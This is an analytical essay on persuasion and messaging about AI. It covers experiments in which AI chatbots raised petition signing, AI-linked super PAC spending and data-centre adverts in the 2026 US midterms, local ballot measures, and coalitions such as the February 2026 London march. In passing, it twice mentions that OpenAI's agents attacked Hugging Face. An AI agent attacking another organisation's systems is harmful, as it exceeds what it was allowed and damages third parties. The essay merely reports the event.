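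LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026) describes a Facebook trial with Extinction Rebellion, in which Ganga Shreedhar and her colleagues showed advertisements for local climate talks to more than 350,000 users around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. The advertisements either told people to act or asked them politely, and showed floods, protests or a diverse group of people. The most effective advertisement told people not to stand by idly and showed a flood. Users around Birmingham responded most and those around Cardiff least, although Cardiff faces a higher risk of flooding.

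Shreedhar sensibly concludes that campaigns should test messages by location, but her results also support a broad message. Polite requests did worse than direct instructions in all three cities and with every kind of picture. The cities differed in how many people responded, which would help a campaign decide where to hold its talks. The researchers could count only clicks, not attendance at the talks.

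### Changing minds and getting people to act

The gap between opinions and actions appears again in two British experiments on petition signing. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 adults. AI models talked to some of them about causes such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and facial recognition, and to a control group about something neutral, such as recycling. Participants could then sign a real petition with their name and email address.

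The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are large, but the researchers paid people to take part, and few voters would spend seven minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot without being paid.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the first experiment, giving people facts about the issue raised their support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other approaches, but both raised signing by about the same amount. The second experiment compared eight approaches. Giving people facts was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points,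 and letting the model combine all the approaches raised it by 23.7.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between an approach's effect on opinion and its effect on signing. However, they could have missed a fairly strong correlation, because they compared only 15 combinations of model and approach in the first experiment and eight approaches in the second. The finding that facts did poorly in the second experiment is more convincing, because the researchers had planned that comparison in advance.

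They also found that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. This fits the British climate study, in which tailoring helped only with existing supporters. A campaign may therefore gain more by writing one message for supporters and another for everyone else than by dividing people by age or party. Many supporters are easy to find because they are on the campaign's mailing list.

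### Which results are likely to hold for AI

Many people's opinions on AI are probably weaker than their opinions on immigration or a presidential candidate. The advertisements in Hewitt's collection had smaller effects in the presidential race, where voters already knew the candidates, than in less prominent contests. The effects also varied more between advertisements in the less prominent contests. If AI resembles those contests, both a campaign and the AI companies can expect a good message to beat a mediocre one by more than it would on a familiar issue.

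Survey experiments probably exaggerate what either side could achieve, because participants have to watch or read the message. In a field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that online advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times had a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote in local areas. They also note that such effects tend to fade quickly, so a campaign that persuades people in spring may need to persuade them again before an autumn vote.

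Moral reframing may be less effective on AI. Feinberg and Willer designed it for people who reject a policy, and most American conservatives already want the government to keep AI under human control. Their usual objection is to regulation in general, so describing the policy differently may persuade them more than a different moral argument for its goal. Reframing should also help less on AI if it works mainly because the argument is new, since most arguments about AI are still new to most people.

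The role of the parties is the part most likely to change. In Tappin's study, the gain from tailoring came mainly from an issue on which Republicans and Democrats had taken opposite sides for years. On AI, both parties' voters still share several of the main worries, so choosing messages by party should help less for now. If party leaders take clear sides, that could change within one election season, and a message that now works on both parties' voters might start to sound partisan.

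## AI messages in elections, petitions and local disputes

In the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns spent heavily on messages about AI, and voters in dozens of towns decided whether to restrict data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Voters saw or heard these messages in everyday life, among many others, and their choices had consequences. But nobody assigned the messages at random, so we can't tell from the results what effect any one of them had.

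### Adverts that left out AI

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on federal elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen, wants light national rules. Public First, which gets much of its money from the AI company Anthropic, wants stricter safeguards. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Public First says it spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

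Many of their adverts never mentioned AI. Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advert calling Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The advert did not mention AI, only technology investment that would help to defeat China. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that groups with AI money told Republicans in Utah that Trump had praised Celeste Maloy, and told Democrats in Oregon that Val Hoyle stood up to drug companies. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) describes the same pattern across the country, with Democrats often hearing that a candidate would stand up to Trump and Republicans hearing that Trump had endorsed one.

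This was tailoring to party loyalty rather than to people's views on AI. Public First's committees did it too, even though polls suggested that most voters agreed with them about regulation. Strategists on both sides apparently thought that appeals to party loyalty would win more votes than messages about AI, at least in the primaries. They may also have preferred voters not to ask who was paying.

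The networks' results are little evidence about the effect of messages on AI. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis of official records that HR NEWS summarises. Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

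Leading the Future did make AI regulation the issue in one contest. It launched its first two adverts together in December 2025 (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). One was the Texas advert for Gober, and the other attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York who had written the state's AI law. The network later spent $8 million against Bores, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

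Gober won his primary and Bores lost his, so Leading the Future got the result it wanted both times, after praising a Trump loyalist in one race and attacking a regulator in the other. These results don't show that either message was effective, because the races had different candidates and different parties' voters, and the side that spent less won in New York. The attack on Bores also reached OpenAI's employees, who were not its intended audience. They objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, more than three times what the network had spent on beating Bores.

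### Both parties against data centres

Candidates were much more willing to talk about data centres. Between January and August 2026, campaigns and outside groups spent over $22 million on pro-Republican adverts that mentioned data centres and over $21 million on pro-Democratic ones, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* that the total had reached $173 million by the end of October, though the two counts may cover different races. In *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, Greenwood (2026) cites an analysis that found more than 700 candidates ran digital adverts on the subject.

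Democrats and Republicans made largely the same argument, that data centres get too many tax breaks and push up electricity bills. In Wisconsin, an advert promised that the Democrat David Crowley would stop data centres "from making your energy bills skyrocket". In Florida, the Republican Byron Donalds promised to protect families from data centres that "jack up utility rates". Rival campaigns separately arrived at something close to a broad message.

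Democrats and Republicans shared a complaint but added different arguments to it, and they agreed less on the remedy. Michael Franz, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, told NPR that Democrats could bring in the environment, while Republicans could present themselves as opponents of big corporations and an uncaring system. A Republican operative said that the most popular position the party had found was to allow data centres that pay for their own energy.

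Donalds's case also shows how little control donors have over a candidate's message. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for him, but he ended up supporting state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose.

President Trump had called data centres "absolutely beautiful", but his own super PAC sent out a mailer accusing Jamie Ager, a Democrat in North Carolina, of being "open to large AI data centers", according to Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers*. Ager had in fact supported a short moratorium. The super PAC must have expected opposition to data centres to win votes if it was willing to contradict Trump.

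Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) makes a similar argument about Democrats. The group, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 races with adverts about AI or about holding those companies to account, compared with two such adverts between 2020 and 2024. It reasons that campaigns test messages before paying to run them, so more than 130 campaigns must have found that this message worked.

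That is some evidence, but it does not amount to 136 independent pieces, because campaigns copy each other and hire the same consultants. They also rarely publish their tests, which may have compared adverts about data centres with adverts about health care or crime. Such a comparison would show that the subject was worth raising, but not which argument about AI persuades people most.

Candidates could adopt a popular message and still lose. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and beat him, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Voters may have doubted his sincerity or opposed him for other reasons.

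### Ohio and South Carolina

Two Democrats who challenged Republican senators used different messages about technology. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran adverts calling the incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown's campaign committee spent 38% of its advertising money in July and August on adverts that discussed data centres (Marketing Brew, *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms*, 2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran on a wider technology programme that included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026).

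Brown beat Husted by 50% to 45.1%. Andrews beat Darline Graham even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier and committees linked to Leading the Future spent about $4.8 million on Graham.

Andrews's win is weak evidence for the message about children, even though Andrews probably had the harder race. Democrats also won in Texas, where Hinojosa talked about data centres, and the whole country was moving towards the party. Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026), in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, attribute the result mainly to inflation, corruption and voters' exhaustion with Trump. About two-thirds of voters said his policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voted for a Democrat for the House. An advert about electricity bills would have reached people who already blamed Republicans for their bills.

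Build American AI, an industry group linked to Leading the Future, spent at least $2.5 million on television adverts in Ohio that said data centres meant work for "electricians, engineers, manufacturers", according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). The adverts supported no candidate. Husted's defeat and the heavy local votes against data centres suggest that the jobs message didn't persuade enough voters, but opposition might have been stronger without it.

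Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated in the places where it needed to. She was explaining a defeat in hindsight, but she may be right about general elections. Gober won a Republican primary, where worry about China is probably more common, with an advert that used the same theme. The advert also called him a Trump conservative, so we can't tell whether the China theme helped.

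### What voters said about their reasons

Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% of voters in the exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* explains that the network broadcasters and the Associated Press share one large voter survey, so the same figures in several news reports aren't independent evidence.

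Those shares are larger than the pre-election polls on AI would suggest. But voters could call several issues crucial, and more than half called government corruption crucial. People may also rate data centres higher when asked about them than when asked to name an issue unprompted. When the survey asked for the top issue facing the country, most voters chose the economy or the state of democracy, according to the Associated Press's *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

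Opposition to new data centres crossed party lines, but most voters stayed with their party. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In each state for which CBS published figures, majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas were opposed. People almost everywhere agreed with the message, but many Republicans gave more weight to their party when they voted.

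The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

Some people might have decided to vote for Brown first, then heard his adverts and adopted his view of data centres. Controlling for party doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't separate a Republican who switched because of data centres from one who switched because of petrol prices and then heard the Democrat's other arguments. A survey that interviewed the same people in spring and autumn could show whether their choice of candidate or their view of data centres changed first.

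The same researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise, appearance and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or its companies | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

This is odd, because both parties argued about bills in their adverts. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked directly about electricity costs, 77% of Americans were concerned that data centres would raise them. Perhaps few people think of bills first, but most are concerned once somebody mentions them. The environment's lead also fits Social Change Lab's British trial, in which environmental harm did most to make people willing to act. An advert that led with water might have done better than one that led with bills, at least among Democrats, but the campaigns have published no comparison.

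It is harder to tell how messages about AI affected young voters. About seven in ten voters under 30 supported Democrats for the House, after splitting almost evenly in the 2024 presidential race. In *Data centres to deepfakes*, Birnbaum and Allison describe growing hostility to AI among young people who fear for entry-level jobs. But most voters under 30 said they were voting to express opposition to Trump. Voters under 30 also made up only about a tenth of the electorate, so a message about AI could have mattered a great deal to them without changing many results.

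### Local votes on data centres

Local ballot measures come closer to a vote on the issue itself, because no candidate's name is attached. When WOWO published *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, voters had gone against data centres in 44 of the 47 measures across the country and in favour in one, with two still to be counted. The vote in favour was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

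Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio. Some reports give 18 communities there and others give 21 measures, which can both be right because Wilmington alone voted on four zoning changes. These are some of the results, from WOWO and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

| Community | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | Restrict data centres | 87% in favour |
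| Trenton | Ban those over 25 megawatts | 80% in favour |
| Wilmington | Allow them on four sites | About 80% against each |
| Sunbury | Ban large ones | 79% in favour |
| Upper Sandusky | Ban them | Nearly 77% in favour |
| Piqua | Ban them | About two to one in favour |

Piqua's voters also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta, the owner of Facebook.

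These margins exaggerate opposition in the state as a whole, because towns usually vote on such a measure after a company has proposed a project there or residents have organised against one. In Trenton, Barry Blankenship began leading a group of opponents after companies proposed two projects near his home. Across Ohio, 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities in an October poll by Ohio Northern University, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that the measures varied from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. The institute favours light regulation, but this is still a fair reason not to count every vote for a measure as a vote for a ban.

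Residents gave reasons that people of any party could share. They told WVXU about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept plans secret. Opponents in Upper Sandusky also talked about farmland. The Ohio Northern poll found little difference between cities, suburbs and farming areas, so there was no obvious need for separate messages.

Much of the opposition to data centres has little to do with controlling AI. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, said she does not oppose AI in general. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues instead that data centres symbolise people's fear of being replaced by AI. The exit poll partly supports him, since the voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centres. But only 13% of people in the August survey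 mentioned distrust of AI or AI companies without being prompted. Moving a project to another state would give most residents what they asked for without making the AI system any safer.

### A march, a petition and the size of the demand

Local opposition to data centres has grown large. By a count that campaigners often cite, more than 800 groups in 49 states are organising against them, and opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. Stalled projects may still go ahead, so the second figure mostly reflects delays.

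Critics of extinction messages conclude that people act on nearby harms and not on extinction. They contrast PauseAI's march in London in February 2026 with a petition from the same period against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people reportedly came to the march, which was the group's biggest protest so far. The petition reportedly collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project.

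Signatures and march attendance don't measure the same thing. Signing a petition takes a minute, while a march can take a day and a train fare, so 300 marchers may represent more effort than 1,800 signatures. The Pennsylvanians may also have signed because they would have had to live next to the data centre. The marchers wanted something much harder to get, since a town council can refuse a data centre but nobody in London can halt AI development around the world. People who found PauseAI's message completely convincing might still have stayed at home because they saw no chance of success.

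Conserve Ohio offers a better comparison because it made much the same demand locally and statewide. The group helped towns write charter amendments against data centres over 25 megawatts, and is also collecting signatures to put that limit in the state constitution. It began collecting in April and had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). It will need more than 459,000, because the requirement is 10% of the votes cast for governor and turnout was unusually high.

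The argument was no less persuasive across the state than in the town. In the Ohio Northern poll, 57% of adults supported legal restrictions and caps on the power that large data centres use. But the state effort required more organising, which is a reason to expect that a national or global demand would be hard to win even with a good message.

A campaign could separate the effect of its message from the effect of its demand by sending two leaflets that ask people to sign the same petition against a data centre. Half of the households in a town, chosen at random, would get a leaflet about water and bills, and the other half would get one about companies losing control of AI.

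### Messages about advanced AI

Candidates seldom featured extinction as prominently as bills in their adverts, but some did mention it. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said on election night that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their AI "risks human extinction". The line names the danger and the people responsible for it in one sentence, as Stone recommends for other harms. Ossoff won decisively, but he said this after voting had ended, so it shows that a successful politician thinks the idea is safe to use, but not how many votes it would win.

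Outside elections, ControlAI has warned British politicians about catastrophic risk from AI. With three full-time staff, it reportedly persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures in public. This is evidence that such warnings don't put everyone off. However, a politician briefed in person can ask questions for half an hour, much like Soares's audience at Harvard, and can support a statement without casting a difficult vote.

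The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has spent millions of dollars on advertising to the public. Spending shows how many people might have seen a message, but not how many it persuaded or whether it persuaded some groups more than others. The institute could measure both by running its advertisements in randomly chosen towns, then surveying people of different ages and parties in those towns and in towns without the advertisements.

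## How different messages affect coalitions of AI campaigners

A message that persuades voters can still drive away a campaign's partners. Groups that want AI controlled often make the same demand for different reasons, and such coalitions can work well. In the late 1990s, European environmentalists, farmers, consumer groups and religious groups all opposed genetically modified crops. Some feared for wildlife and others objected to tampering with nature, but they all wanted governments to stop approving new ones. For several years from 1999, the European Union approved almost none.

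AI campaigners have a harder task because they often want different things as well. An illustrator and a computer scientist could both campaign to slow AI down, but a law that made companies pay for artwork would satisfy the illustrator without addressing the computer scientist's fear of extinction.

### How groups combine their messages

The sociologist David Snow and three colleagues gave the classic account of this work in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986). Frame alignment means connecting a group's message to what potential supporters already care about. They described four kinds, shown here with invented AI examples.

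| Kind | What campaigners do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Contact people who already agree but have no link to the group | A safety group writes to parents who want limits on chatbots |
| Amplification | Stress a value that people already hold | It reminds them that toy makers must test their products |
| Extension | Add a concern that matters to new supporters but not to the original aim | It takes up copyright to attract artists |
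| Transformation | Persuade people to see the subject differently | Someone who thought of AI as a handy tool comes to see it as something nobody controls |

Extension, which adds a new concern to a message, is the riskiest approach for a coalition because existing members may not want it. The sociologist Sarah Babb found that it caused instability in the American labour movement after the Civil War, when labour leaders took up a campaign for paper money.

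Campaigners can also avoid an argument by choosing a vague word. The political scientists Daniel Béland and Robert Cox (2016) use the term "coalition magnet" for an idea that attracts groups with different aims. Sustainability is one of their examples. A company can take it to mean growth that lasts and an environmentalist can take it to mean limits on growth, so they can avoid disagreeing until somebody has to write the law.

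According to a third theory, a movement's most extreme members, known as its radical flank, can make the moderates look reasonable or give the whole movement a bad name. Herbert Haines found the first effect in the American civil rights movement, where donations to moderate organisations rose in the 1960s as other black activists became more militant.

### The London march of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched through London with groups that mainly oppose the harm AI does now. Its chief partner was Pull the Plug, founded a few months earlier by Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Assemble, which also took part, promotes citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts and then decide what should happen.

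Transformer estimated that the crowd peaked at about 300, and Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer, describes thousands of marchers, far more than the organisers claimed. Transformer met a musician, three picture-book authors and illustrators, and a computing graduate who feared human extinction. One of the illustrators had spent six hours on a flag calling AI "the thief of everything". Many marchers mentioned data centres and water.

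The organisers gave their own supporters different reasons to join the march. PauseAI warned of human extinction on its sign-up page, and in its press release PauseAI (2026) quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the world was heading for a loss of control. Pull The Plug wrote about children confiding in chatbots and discrimination by AI in the police and the courts, though it also mentioned experts' fears of AI "going rogue". Another sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, described how AI is changing the way people work, write and talk to each other. Real Media's *Pull The Plug* presented the march as a call for regulation, on which the Labour government had made slow progress.

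| Who was speaking | Main concern | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Extinction and loss of control | Heads of AI companies to say they would support a pause |
| Pull The Plug | A few billionaires making decisions for everyone | A public say, through citizens' assemblies |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | Nature, jobs and who controls the technology | A pause while the public decides |

Even the name of the march varied. It was an "AI Safety March" on one version of PauseAI's sign-up page and "March Against the Machines" on another. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the group's work by its organiser, calls it the "March for AI Safety".

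The joint statement to the government was broader than any of these messages. The campaigners wanted AI "made safe, and democratically controlled by the public", according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). They asked for binding citizens' assemblies, stronger safeguards on advanced AI and a global pause in research on the most powerful systems.

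These demands could conflict. If the government promised to carry out an assembly's decisions, the assembly might decide against a pause. If scientists learned how to build powerful AI safely, PauseAI would have what it asked for, but people who opposed rule by billionaires would still object. Nobody had to choose between the demands in February because the government was offering neither a pause nor a binding assembly.

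Similarly, campaigners who called for a "pause" meant different things by it. PauseAI wants one that lasts until researchers know how to make powerful AI safe, while the Extinction Rebellion volunteer wanted one long enough for people to decide together what to build.

Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that the organisers had different concerns and did not agree on everything, but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Admitting these differences publicly makes the coalition less vulnerable to someone exposing them.

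One exchange at the march also showed how hard it is to guess what a stranger cares about. A passer-by asked the Extinction Rebellion volunteer what she feared most about AI. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but told him about data centres' energy and water use because that was easier to explain. He turned out to be a lawyer worried about his job, because AI sometimes drafted documents better than he did.

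### Keeping the groups distinct

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, kept its message separate from its partner's. He explains in *Joseph Miller's quick takes* that PauseAI had its own sign-up page and demands so that its message would stay focused on the risks of future AI. He adds that most people in AI safety like the idea of a broad coalition but have misgivings about actually working with groups that don't emphasise extinction.

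This arrangement is a form of tailoring that let two groups march together with different messages. It also makes the size of the crowd hard to interpret. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the two groups turned out in equal numbers. A reader of the review pointed out that only about 150 of the 300 marchers had therefore come to ask for a pause, so the total exaggerates how fast PauseAI's own support was growing.

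PauseAI UK used a narrower message for its next big London march, the "March Against AI Extinction" on 21 November. Hundreds of people came, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, and those quoted spoke mainly about extinction. One said cyber security was a massive concern but a separate one.

That turnout is evidence that people will march about extinction. It can't show whether the narrow message worked better than the coalition's, because between the two marches PauseAI had grown and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. "Hundreds" could also mean 300 again or the 600 PauseAI UK had hoped for.

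### Signatures from left and right

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The signatories included Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

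The two conditions, safety and public consent, match the two halves of the London demand. A short introduction listed worries about jobs, freedom, dignity, national security and extinction, so each signatory could find a familiar reason for signing.

Their own explanations differed more. Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was only a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising. Companies can do both with existing systems, so the prohibition would not stop them. Bannon's programme, *War Room*, has long attacked AI as part of transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond human limits.

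A signature is a weak test of an alliance because it doesn't commit the signatory to anything further. If Congress had tried to turn the sentence into law, supporters would have had to decide whether they wanted a ban and who would judge whether scientists agreed.

In 2025 Republican leaders wanted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the American Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, led the effort to remove it. Blackburn spoke about protecting children online and about Tennessee's musicians, whose voices state law protects from imitation, while Cantwell spoke about consumer protection, including laws against robocalls and deepfakes.

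The shared text was easy to agree on because it only deleted the proposed moratorium and didn't require agreement on a replacement. Blackburn was willing to let federal law override state law once Congress had passed protections for children and privacy, while many Democrats wanted states to keep their powers. The vote margin makes the alliance look larger than it was, because supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once they saw that it would fail.

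The alliance nearly split just before the vote. Blackburn had agreed to a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and made exceptions for some laws protecting children and performers. She withdrew her support after campaigners objected that the exceptions were too weak. Stronger exceptions might have satisfied the people who cared most about children and performers, leaving those worried about other dangers without a majority.

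### Extinction and present harms

People who focus on extinction and people who focus on present harms argued in public long before they marched together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter overlooked worker exploitation, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

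Campaigners who focus on present harms argue that AI is already harming people, and that these people need help now. They also think that warnings about superhuman machines help AI companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are and by drawing attention away from the companies' choices.

Campaigners who focus on extinction argue that it would be far worse than any present harm and impossible to reverse, and that paying artists or correcting biased software would not prevent it. Some safety campaigners add that people told about superintelligence tend to picture a better chatbot, and that talking about today's chatbots reinforces the mistake. They want an international halt, which they think politicians will support only if they understand why it is necessary. They would welcome a broad coalition if they instead had a modest bill that needed only more votes.

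Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that reading about one kind of danger does little to make people dismiss the other. Organisations may still compete, because rally speaking slots and charity staff are limited. Nobody appears to have measured whether a group that joins a coalition loses attention for its own concern.

PauseAI's organisers disagree about whether concern about other AI harms leads people to worry about extinction. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes worries about jobs and autonomous weapons as stepping stones to worry about extinction. The PauseAI organiser who failed to interest opponents of AI art had lost faith in that idea. Neither has figures on what new members believed before and after they joined.

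A campaign can't entirely control which message recruits people. News about catastrophic harms can also bring people into a group that set out to oppose present ones. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined one such group, Pull the Plug, in 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face and a researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone.

Leading figures from the two sides signed a joint declaration on 27 March 2026, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). The Elders are a group of former political leaders. Russell and Bengio signed alongside Kate Crawford, who studies how AI harms workers and the environment, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology.

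The signatories asked for urgent action on peace and security, human rights, and the environment. They mentioned catastrophic risks from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but not extinction or loss of control. They also wanted "AI safety" broadened to include AI's social, political and economic effects. A month earlier Russell had told PauseAI that building superintelligence amounted to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet.

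The people worried about extinction therefore conceded more on the wording. They may have considered this a minor concession, since more international oversight could also help with their concern. The declaration proposed no particular law, so the signatories still did not have to agree on one.

### Environmental groups and the climate movement

Environmental organisations have tried to use the word "justice" to connect several concerns. Low (2026), in *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, draws on nine interviews with their staff and on eight publications. The first to take up AI were mostly small groups that combine digital and environmental work, and individual branches of federations such as Friends of the Earth. They argue that the same poor communities often suffer from environmental damage, bad working conditions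 and surveillance. More than 130 organisations signed a joint statement for an AI summit in Paris, with 15 demands for keeping AI within environmental limits.

The word may work less well outside these networks. Low studied organisations, not the public, so the research can't show whether a conservative who opposes a data centre because of its effect on farmland or bills would feel comfortable in a campaign for "climate and digital justice".

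The groups also disagree on some points. One interviewee remembered meetings about AI that covered racial bias, inequality and the collapse of democracy but left little room for climate change. WWF Sweden was more hopeful than most and co-wrote a report on how AI could help the environment. Some charities may care more about AI saving them work than about its energy use. Another interviewee said social media makes it very hard for campaigners to publish anything more nuanced than a demand to stop something now.

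The interviewees wanted closer contact between groups, but mostly to learn each other's views rather than to agree on a shared position. One interviewee feared that groups working separately could be "divided and conquered", and Blackburn's near-compromise suggests this fear is realistic.

Social Change Lab thinks AI campaigners could learn from climate campaigners. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote its report, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate groups use many tactics but share one goal, to slow and reverse global heating. No such goal unites striking Hollywood writers, opponents of data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence. Rogers suggests these groups might find one if they met regularly.

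Meetings may not be able to resolve the differences between AI campaigners' goals, because achieving one goal does not necessarily advance another. An author who wins a copyright case does not make AI less likely to escape human control, whereas closing a coal plant lowers emissions whether people did it for the climate or for cleaner air.

A few demands address several concerns. PauseAI UK is assembling a coalition for a law that would make developers liable for harm their AI causes. Parents, artists and victims of a large cyberattack could all use such a law. It would do less to prevent extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, although the threat of lawsuits over smaller harms might make companies more careful.

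Others doubt that a broad movement would help at all. The researcher Anton Leicht expects slogans to take it over and lead to unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that people who understand the subject poorly would outnumber everyone else, citing arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Rogers replies that experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. The London march was too small and too recent to settle these predictions.

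### Partners who use disruptive tactics

Pull the Plug began disrupting events in the autumn of 2026. Its members interrupted a dinner in London where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak, and one climbed on a chair at an AI conference to give a speech that drew 153,000 likes on Instagram. Other AI campaigns have rejected direct action, according to Formosa Deportiva. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal.

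Some research on the radical flank suggests that radical protests can help moderate campaigners, even when the protests are unpopular. Rogers cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the protests, but Social Change Lab credits them with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. This is only one case, and ministers may have acted for other reasons, such as energy prices.

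In experiments on animal rights and climate change, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that support for a moderate group rose when another group used radical tactics, but not when the other group merely had a more radical agenda. If this holds for AI, calls for a total ban won't by themselves make safety tests look moderate.

Rogers warns that violence can bring down a whole movement. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over a threat that an activist had allegedly made, and both PauseAI and the activist's group, Stop AI, condemned violence. No study has measured how the threat or Pull the Plug's stunts affected support for other AI groups. Volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI rose to 681 in one week of September 2026, but that was the week the researcher publicly warned that AI could kill everyone.

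### How tailored messages could break a coalition

A coalition that tells different audiences different things may make conflicting promises. It could promise artists that companies will have to pay to train AI on their work, and promise conservatives that it wants only a few narrow safety rules. If it won, it would have to break one of those promises. This is still conjecture for AI coalitions, because none has yet won a law broad enough to test its promises.

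There is more evidence that messages reach people they weren't meant for. Experiments have shown that voters can turn against a candidate who appeals to a group the voters don't belong to. The clearest case among AI campaigns is the industry's attack on Alex Bores. Leading the Future lost a large donation because the attack offended staff at the donor's company.

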